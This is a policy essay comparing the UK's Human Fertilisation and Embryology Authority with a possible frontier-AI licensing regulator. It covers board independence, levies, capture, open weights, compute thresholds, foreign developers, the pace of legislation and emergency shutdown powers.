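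Under graded penalties, rich companies may treat fines as the price of breaking the rules. For a company worth $1 trillion, a $200 million fine is only 0.02% of its value. The law could set the maximum fine as a share of worldwide revenue, but a timid regulator might still choose the mildest penalty every time. Parliament could reduce this risk by requiring a stronger penalty for each repeated breach unless the regulator publishes its reasons for holding back.

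### The attempts to merge the HFEA

A regulator can also lose its independence to the government. Ministers have considered moving the HFEA's work to larger bodies several times, which could have effectively abolished it. A government review in 2010 looked at transferring functions from the HFEA and the Human Tissue Authority, which regulates the use of human tissue and organs, to the CQC and a new research regulator. The government left the idea out of the Health and Social Care Act 2012 because the existing law was complex and a smooth transfer would have taken a lot of work.

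In 2012 the government put a similar proposal to public consultation, and 75% of respondents opposed it. They feared that the two small bodies would lose their expertise and the trust of the people they regulated, and that the CQC's main business would crowd out their work. A review in 2013 recommended keeping the bodies separate but sharing some services, which led them to appoint a joint finance director.

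The Department of Health announced another review in June 2015, and by 2017 it had found that a merger offered no clear benefit that would justify the risks. Green also advised against a merger in 2023. He saw some advantages in moving the HFEA's licensing and inspection work in England to the CQC, which had over 3,000 employees, but nobody he interviewed supported the move.

These reviews seem to have been about saving money and simplifying administration, and there is no sign that ministers wanted to punish the HFEA for a decision. But a regulator that must justify its existence every few years has reason to avoid quarrels with the government and to stay on good terms with its licensees. Respondents who helped save the HFEA cited its good relations with the sectors it regulated. An AI regulator that owed its survival to AI companies' support would find it harder to refuse them.

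The 1990 Act gave the HFEA some protection, because ministers could not repeal it quickly. AISI has no statute of its own, so ministers could merge or close it without a vote in Parliament.

Appointments give ministers a less visible form of influence. The health secretary can remove an HFEA member only for long absence or for being unable or unfit to do the job, not for an unpopular decision. But ministers decide whether to reappoint members when their terms of up to three years end. The second terms of the chair and deputy chair both end in early 2027, and government guidance discourages a third. Members of an AI board could instead serve a single term of six or seven years, so they would not need to please a minister to be reappointed. However, a member who turned out to be bad at the job would then stay for longer.

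### Money and staff in an AI regulator

If a regulator with 100 staff cost £20 million a year and five AI developers split the cost equally, each would pay £4 million, a small expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions on a single training run. But if one developer left the country or lost its licence, the regulator would lose a fifth of its income, a far larger share than the HFEA loses when a clinic closes.

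Charging for each approved training run would be the worst way to design the levy, because every refusal would cost the regulator money. Parliament could instead fix the regulator's budget for five years and divide the bill according to each company's past revenue, whether or not its applications succeeded. If a company left, the others or the Treasury would have to make up the difference. Relying on the Treasury would bring back political pressure, though a guarantee written into the Act would be harder for a minister to withdraw than an annual grant.

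Staffing would be a more serious weakness. The HFEA loses about a fifth of its IT specialists each year, but the private employers who attract them are not all fertility clinics. For an expert in frontier AI, the best-paying employers would often be the companies the regulator licensed. Even an honest inspector might hesitate to write a harsh report about a likely future employer.

A cooling-off period would bar staff from working for a licensee for a year or two after they left. This could deter good engineers from taking the job, since the ban would cover most of the interesting work in their field. The government could pay former staff during the ban. If ten people left each year and each received £150,000 for a year, the payments would cost £1.5 million a year, or 7.5% of a £20 million annual budget. This seems worth paying. A shorter ban might be enough for junior staff who had never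 handled a licence application.

The regulator should also worry about recruits who come from the companies. They would be valuable because they knew the companies' weaknesses, but they might hold shares or hope to go back. The regulator could require them to sell their shares and keep them off their former employer's cases for two years. With only a few licensees, the two-year restriction could prevent the regulator's best expert on a company from working on that company's application.

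### Access, outlook and ministers

An AI regulator would depend on its licensees for information even more than the HFEA does. An HFEA inspector can count the embryos in a clinic's freezer, but only a developer's staff know all the ways they have tried to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. Testers who depend on developers for voluntary access, as AISI's do, also have a reason to soften critical reports, and outsiders could not easily tell if they had.

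One safeguard is to separate testing from licensing. A separate institute would test models and publish its methods, and the regulator would decide what to do about the results. The institute would have no licence fees to lose and no approvals to defend. It should also have a legal right to examine models, or it would still depend on the companies' goodwill. However, each body could leave the hard decision to the other, with the institute saying that it only measures risk and the regulator saying that it only follows the institute's findings. The law could therefore require the regulator to publish a response to every warning from the institute within a fixed time.

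Separation would also not stop both bodies from sharing the industry's outlook. Many frontier researchers trained together, read the same papers and believe that advanced AI is coming soon whatever the government does. Somebody who believes this may think it pointless to refuse a licence, because another company will build the same model. That may be a reasonable view, but the regulator should have to argue for it rather than assume it.

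The HFEA's rule on board membership would help prevent capture. On a board of 14, an AI law could limit people with ties to developers to five, and bar them from being chair or deputy. Those ties should include shares in developers, and consultancy fees and research grants from them, as well as occupation. But a strict definition would exclude many university experts whose work depends on computing that the companies provide. The nine lay members would also need their own technical advisers, because if they could not follow the evidence, they might defer to the five who could, despite being the majority.

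Board members' duty to recuse themselves would also have to be wider than the HFEA's. With five developers, a general rule on security might cost one company a great deal and leave the others unaffected, so it would be much like a decision about that company's licence. A member with ties to any developer could speak about such rules but not vote on them. The board would lose the votes of its most experienced members on the subjects they knew best, which is acceptable if their arguments were still on the record.

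Keeping the regulator independent of ministers would be harder. The government wants investment and early access to new models, and Reynolds has already given the risk of losing access as a reason not to require independent tests. A minister could press an AI regulator to approve a licence without ordering it to, for example by mentioning that the company was about to choose where to build its next data centre. Parliament could allow ministers to intervene in a licence only through a written direction that they published and defended in the Commons. Directions concerning national security would have to stay secret, so a small committee of MPs cleared to see them would need to check that ministers were not using secrecy to hide a commercial favour.

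### When a licence protects the companies that have one

Licensees can also benefit from strict rules, because they keep competitors out. Suppose meeting a licence's conditions costs £20 million per model. That adds 2% to the cost of a £1 billion project but 40% to the cost of a £50 million one. A large developer could sincerely support the rules for their safety benefits and still gain from the burden on smaller rivals.

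The HFEA charged only £500 for a new clinic licence in 2022-23, so the fee itself cannot have kept many clinics out. It handled three new licence applications and 50 renewals in 2025-26, but these figures do not show whether regulation discouraged anyone from applying. Clinics would need expensive laboratories and trained embryologists even without regulation.

Capture would be a greater danger in AI because the first licensees would help write the standards. An inexperienced regulator would ask the leading companies what good practice was, and might then require everyone to use their methods. A newcomer with a safer but unfamiliar method would have to persuade officials who had learned the subject from its competitors. It would be reasonable to suspect capture if the regulator kept requiring a method after outside tests showed that a cheaper one worked as well.

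Parliament should base any exemption on a model's abilities rather than the company's size, because a small company can make a dangerous model, especially as training becomes cheaper. Public money could pay for a small developer's first round of official tests, though taxpayers might object to subsidising a private company's product. The regulator could also publish how long it took to decide each application and how often it refused newcomers and established developers. A difference between the two groups would not prove unfairness, since newcomers might have weaker applications, but the regulator would have to explain it.

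## Where the comparison fails: numbers, premises, borders and speed

A regulator with an independent board and a secure budget could still fail if the work it licensed moved out of its reach. The HFEA knows who its licensees are and where they work. They are all in Britain, and their science has moved slowly enough for Parliament to take years over each change in the law. Frontier AI differs from embryo research in all of these ways, but some of the differences weaken the case for copying the HFEA more than others.

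### A handful of developers and millions of copies

The HFEA oversaw 136 clinics and research establishments in 2025-26 and carried out 92 inspections, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026). At that rate it inspects the average licensee about every 18 months, within the Act's two-year limit. An unlicensed IVF clinic would be hard to hide, because its patients, suppliers and staff would know about it.

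There are far fewer frontier AI developers than fertility clinics, which makes part of the job easier. A regulator with five licensees could keep inspectors at each company all year, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power stations. But it would have fewer incident reports to compare. Clinics sent the HFEA 1,064 in 2025-26, including near misses, and the HFEA issued 17 alerts. Each developer might also dismiss another's accident as peculiar to the other company's model.

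The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says the government is considering how to identify and report AI near misses. Pooling reports with other countries would help. However, Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the government wants the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to restrict international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, Britain's intelligence alliance with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A British regulator bound by that restriction could share accident reports with the United States but not with China.

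The advantage of small numbers ends when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model or change it, and nobody keeps a list of who has done so.

| Part of the licence | While the developer keeps the weights | After it publishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to train | The regulator can refuse or stop the run | Too late |
| Permission to publish | The regulator can refuse | Too late |
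| Security conditions | They protect the weights from thieves | They have no purpose |
| Inspection and a named executive | They cover the developer's staff and sites | They cover only companies that openly run the model as a business |
| Suspension | It switches the model off | It stops the developer's own service but leaves every copy running |
| A criminal ban on a particular use | It binds the developer | It binds everyone, but the police have to find the offender |

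Changing a published model takes little computing. Suppose somebody retrains a model that took 10^25 operations to train, using a ten-thousandth of that computing, so that it no longer refuses to help with crimes. One machine with eight H100 chips could finish in about a day and a half at full capacity. The compute licence that ControlAI proposes applies to data centres with more than twelve times that machine's capacity. ControlAI's application licence would cover a company that sold the altered model in Britain, since the company would need customers and therefore a public name, but it would do little about a person who used the model at home.

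The HFEA has faced smaller versions of this problem. Some women find sperm donors online and make private arrangements, which can put their health at serious risk and leave it unclear who the child's legal parents are. The HFEA admitted in 2023 that it was "difficult to see how any regulatory regime could effectively tackle such arrangements".

The HFEA has also lost control of donor information. The Act makes its register the official source of donors' identities, and people conceived from donations made since April 2005 can learn their donor's name at 18. Cheap DNA tests and social media now let families trace donors much earlier, including those who donated when the law promised anonymity. The HFEA concluded that nobody could still guarantee anonymity. It proposed letting parents ask for the donor's name from birth and making clinics warn donors that relatives might find them anyway. It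 would keep the register as an accurate record, but no longer rely on it to keep donors' identities secret.

The government can't call back copies of a published model, but it can make them less useful to criminals. It says its pilots with frontier AI have already helped to find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems, and those repairs work whichever model an attacker uses. Parliament could also require companies that make DNA to order to check what customers order.

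The decision to publish is therefore the last point at which a licence has much effect, and refusing permission may only delay the release of a similar model. If Britain stopped one developer from publishing a model and a foreign company published an equally capable one eight months later, the refusal would have gained only those eight months. The delay would be useful mainly if hospitals and banks used it to repair their software.

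### Work that need not happen in one place

HFEA inspections rely on embryos being kept at a known address. The HFEA already replaces some visits with desk-based assessments, and in 2023 it asked for more freedom to inspect remotely. It still considers visits vital, partly because inspectors can talk to staff and patients.

According to the HFEA, some online fertility services exist only as a collection of online parts under a single brand. The HFEA still controls steps for which the patient has to be in a clinic, such as egg collection and embryo transfer, but it cannot monitor much of the work done elsewhere.

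The equivalent step in AI is the large training run, which needs a great many chips. Engineers can write the code, gather the data and adjust the finished model from anywhere. The HFEA also expects the laboratory to become a less reliable point of control, since scientists may one day edit the DNA in eggs or sperm inside the body, with no laboratory stage for the Act to cover. The same may happen to large training runs as algorithms become more efficient.

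A developer could already avoid a rule that applied only to large data centres. It could rent ten sites in different places, each running at 9 × 10^16 operations a second, just under ControlAI's threshold for a compute licence. Together they could complete a run of 10^25 operations in a little over four months, and none of them would need a licence. Training would be less efficient, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and slow connections between sites would leave them idle. But the developer might accept some inefficiency to avoid regulation.

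Parliament could close much of this gap by placing duties on developers and their computing suppliers as well as licensing premises. A developer would have to declare all the computing it used, wherever it was rented, and providers would have to report any sale above a small amount to one customer, so that the regulator could add up the total. Developers might hide behind shell companies, so providers would need to find out who was really paying.

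Renting computing power abroad is harder to control. American export controls long restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, and Chinese laboratories got round them by using Nvidia chips in data centres overseas. The controls now depend on who uses a chip as well as where it is. Since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

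The rule may well have an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the Chinese developer Moonshot would expect the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely. The sources' interests are unknown, but their prediction suggests that a government can apply pressure through rented computing.

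Britain can copy only part of the method. The United States can attach conditions to chips in other countries because American companies design the best ones. Britain has no comparable leverage. It could regulate data centres in Britain and make it an offence for a British company to train a model abroad without a British licence, but neither rule would cover a foreign company training in a foreign data centre. The American rule also restricts who may use the chips, whereas a safety regulator would need to know what the chips were used for.

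A thief can copy a finished model, unlike an embryo, and leave the original in place, so an inspector who counted the models in a data centre would not notice the theft. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It would fit on a pocket-sized drive, or transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

A licence condition could slow this down by capping how much data can leave the machines holding the weights each day. At 10 gigabytes a day, stealing that model over the network would take 100 days, which would give staff time to notice. The cap would work best for models that a company uses only in-house. If ten million customers each read 2,000 words a day from the model, the cap would have to allow about 120 gigabytes a day, and a thief who used all of it could take the whole model in just over a week.

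### Foreign developers and a national law

The 1990 Act could bind British embryo research because the laboratories were in Britain and had good reason to stay. Germany banned almost all research on embryos in the same year. A scientist who wanted to do this work gained more from a British licence than from moving to many other countries, because the licence gave legal protection and the British public had accepted the research.

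British couples travel to clinics abroad for shorter waits, lower prices or treatment that the HFEA would not allow. The HFEA listed overseas services in its annual report among the influences changing fertility care. The best-known case is *R v Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, ex parte Blood* (1997). Diane Blood wanted to conceive with sperm that doctors had taken from her husband while he was dying in a coma. He had not consented in writing, so the HFEA refused to let her use the sperm in Britain or take it abroad. The Court of Appeal agreed that treatment in Britain would be unlawful, but found that the HFEA had not properly weighed her right under European law to seek treatment in another member state. The HFEA reconsidered and allowed her to export the sperm, and a clinic in Belgium treated her.

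Parliament can tolerate leaks of this kind because they do not defeat the purpose of the Act, which is to control how people in Britain treat embryos. The 14-day rule still protects embryos in a London laboratory when a couple goes to Brussels for treatment, and it would do so even if another country allowed research up to day 40.

A law to prevent AI disasters has to protect people in Britain from dangers that can come from anywhere. Every developer in the country could obey its licence while a model trained in Texas or Beijing helped somebody to shut down British hospitals. This is the most damaging difference, because a national licence for embryo research achieves its purpose by itself, while one for frontier AI can achieve only part of its purpose.

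Britain also has few developers to license. Smith, who opposes the government's plans, wrote that Britain has no general-purpose developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. However, Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and a British law could reach its researchers, though its American owner could move the most heavily regulated work elsewhere.

#### The threat of losing access

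Reynolds, the business secretary, built his case against legislation on this dependence. He told the BBC on 6 December that proposing rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). Officials also worry that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator is created. AISI had recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, so without that access the government would know less about the danger.

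Others in government want more than Reynolds does. In the week before his interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm. The two positions are compatible because a norm can exist without a legal duty, but companies would have to be willing to follow it.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI showing that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. Smith blames regulatory friction, but the EU has a binding AI Act and Britain has no equivalent, and their rates differ by only four percentage points. Other European laws on privacy and competition may account for some of that gap. The figures weaken the fear that any AI law would cut a country off, but they are poor evidence about licensing, which is stricter than the EU's rules. In these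 figures, a delay of a few weeks also counts the same as a permanent refusal, and a minor model counts the same as the one a hospital most needs for its cyber defences.

#### What market access can buy

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, has replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The HFEA already uses this kind of leverage over foreign sperm banks. It cannot license a Danish sperm bank, but British clinics may import the bank's sperm only if it meets British conditions, including that the child can learn the donor's identity. Danish banks want British customers, so they supply sperm from donors who qualify.

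How far this works for AI depends on what the condition costs. A developer with revenue of £40 billion a year, 3% of it from Britain, would lose £1.2 billion a year by leaving, so it would probably accept tests and reports that cost £50 million. But if Britain required the company to pause work on its next model for three months, and the company expected that model to earn £10 billion a year worldwide, the pause would cost £2.5 billion and the company would do better to leave.

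The sperm bank can also set aside some donors for Britain, whereas an AI developer usually trains one model for the whole world. Britain could get a version with extra safeguards or a later launch, but not a separately trained model. Market access therefore gives Parliament a fair amount of influence over how companies sell AI in Britain and very little over how they develop it.

The government has been building this kind of leverage into the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In August it published a power for ministers to order companies in critical sectors, including energy, water, transport, health and data centres, to stop buying from a particular supplier or to remove equipment already installed. The power adapts the one Britain used to restrict equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in its 5G networks (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*).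 Ministers would have to publish a notice of each order, but the notice would name only the company that received the order, and they would have no duty to send the supplier a copy.

On 19 October the government added its clause on AI. Telecompaper described the aim as learning how AI cyber security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with regulations and consultation to follow. Smith stressed the clause's worldwide reach and the penalties for developers that refuse to comply. Both descriptions may be right, since a clause with a limited aim can still apply worldwide. Smith explained that if an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the developer could count as a critical supplier and fall within the bill wherever it was based.

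This approach regulates the foreign company through its British customer. It suits AI better than copying the HFEA's licence for premises, because the customer is in Britain and has to obey British law. But it covers only the sectors in the bill, and it gives ministers little power over a developer that publishes its weights for free. They could order the energy company to stop using a downloaded model, but the developer would lose no income.

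Secrecy would also make the leverage less effective. Other clinics learn what to avoid from the HFEA's published reasons. A developer that never found out why a customer had dropped it could not correct the fault, and its rivals would learn nothing. Ministers may sometimes have to hide a security source, but they could still tell the developer which safeguard had failed.

The best solution to the border problem would combine British conditions on important customers with agreements between the countries where the developers are. Those countries would need a way to check each other's claims without handing over trade secrets. The Cabinet Office has promised support for the young field of AI verification, which develops ways to confirm how a company trained and tested a system. If the field succeeds, a British regulator could accept an American inspection, as one country's aviation authority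 accepts another's certificate. Until then, Britain would be relying on claims from other governments that it couldn't check.

### Laws that take years and models that take months

Embryo law has changed slowly even by Parliament's standards:

| Date | Step | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | The Warnock Committee reports | |
| 1990 | Parliament passes the Act | 6 years |
| 2008 | Parliament revises the Act, for the only time | 18 years |
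| 2015 | Ministers and Parliament allow mitochondrial donation | 7 years |
| 2017 | The HFEA grants the first licence for it | 2 years |
| November 2023 | The HFEA publishes its proposals for reform | 6 years |
| June 2026 | The HFEA reports that reform made no progress during the year | 2 years 7 months |

The HFEA first called publicly for specific reforms in 2020. The pandemic delayed its work, but the public consultation in 2023 took less than seven weeks and the report came out seven months later. Most of the delay since then has been in government. Danielle Hamm, the director of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, complained in *We're reviewing the 14-day limit on human embryo research*, published in The House, that the government had not formally responded to the 2023 proposals. The HFEA attributes the delay to pressure on parliamentary time, because some changes require ministers to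 reopen the whole Act.

Frontier developers release models much faster than Parliament has revised the law. If losing its rented chips would double the time between Moonshot's major releases to a year or more, that time must now be around six months. At that pace, a developer would have released five models between the HFEA's proposals and June 2026, and 36 between the original Act and its revision. American companies can be quicker. For example, OpenAI replaced its shelved GPT-6.1 within about two months.

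Individual decisions would also be too slow. In 2025-26 the HFEA took an average of 60 working days from inspecting a clinic to telling it the result. That was under its target of 80, but it is still 12 weeks, almost half the time between models in the Moonshot example. A small regulator can fall behind suddenly. New applications to test embryos for inherited conditions rose from 45 to 84 in a year, and the HFEA finished only 34% of them within 60 working days. The year before, it had met its target 95% of the time, though the target was 75 days for the first eight months.

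The parts of the model that depend on Parliament, especially the definitions and fixed limits, have the most trouble keeping up with rapid change. Licence conditions and guidance can keep up better if the regulator has enough staff. An AI law would therefore need faster ways to act in an emergency and to change its own rules.

#### Stopping first and arguing afterwards

The HFEA can suspend a licence immediately, but almost any other decision that a clinic contests has to wait for the slow appeals process. An AI regulator would need the same power, though with a lower legal threshold than the HFEA's.

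Members of the House of Lords asked in September for emergency powers such as an AI "kill switch" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). *Alex Sobel's amendment*, a draft clause from an MP, would allow regulations to give ministers "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during a security or operational emergency. Ministers would still have to make the regulations, so the power would not exist on the day the bill became law.

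A minister would rightly hesitate to close a whole data centre, because it may also hold hospital records and run payment systems. Shutting down only the dangerous system is safer, but somebody has to know which machines are running it. The regulator should rehearse such a shutdown with operators before an emergency.

Neither order would do much about a system running abroad, beyond cutting off British users, or about copies that had already spread. The Cabinet Office has warned that a major incident involving AI agents could move faster and spread more widely than the incidents governments are used to. The objection in the headline of Kelly's article is also fair, because British firms that depend on foreign AI would suffer when the switch was used, and a minister who knew this might wait too long to use it.

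Sobel would give the power of suspension to a minister, while ControlAI would give it to a board of the regulator, which would also set the licensing thresholds. The HFEA's example supports ControlAI's choice, because the HFEA, a specialist body, can suspend a clinic without first persuading a politician. To prevent misuse, the law could end each suspension after 14 days unless an independent tribunal confirmed it.

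#### Changing the rules in time

Under the Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006, British ministers can quickly amend an Act by order to reduce the burden it imposes. The HFEA thinks such an order might be enough to relax its duty to inspect every two years. But these orders would not help a regulator tighten a rule after an accident, so an AI law would need its own power for that.

Parliament can move quickly when it wants to, as it did over cloning in 2001. The Cabinet Office announced on 12 October that the government would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against AI risks. A week later the government tabled its clause, and on 24 November the Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). This was possible because a suitable bill was already before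 Parliament. Moving this fast left much of the detail for later regulations, and Smith complained that members would have only one real chance to examine the clause.

Expiry dates would bring a suitable bill before Parliament regularly. Parliament has long treated military law this way, and must pass a new Armed Forces Act every five years to keep it in force. Five years is too long for AI, but Parliament could make the definitions and thresholds lapse after two. Governments don't like to let a whole system of law collapse, so they would find time to renew them. However, a company's allies in Parliament could weaken the law simply by delaying its renewal. To prevent this, the old rules could continue for six months after the deadline while a minister explained the delay to the Commons every week.

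A standing scientific panel would help the regulator notice changes early. At the HFEA, the committee that rates add-ons does this job. In 2025-26 it looked ahead at subjects including reproductive organoids, which are small structures grown in the laboratory to resemble reproductive tissue, and the use of AI in fertility treatment. ControlAI proposes a similar advisory group for AI, working closely with the board that sets the thresholds. That link is important because noticing a change does not ensure that the rules are updated. In 2023 the HFEA described embryo models, eggs and sperm grown from other cells, and gene editing inside the body, but the Act still does not cover them.

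The panel's advice should therefore trigger a deadline for ministers. If the panel reported that a definition no longer covered the most capable models, the regulator could apply a temporary rule at once, and ministers would have 90 days to put a permanent rule to Parliament or publish their reasons for refusing. Under that deadline, the government's answer to the HFEA's proposals would have been due in February 2024.
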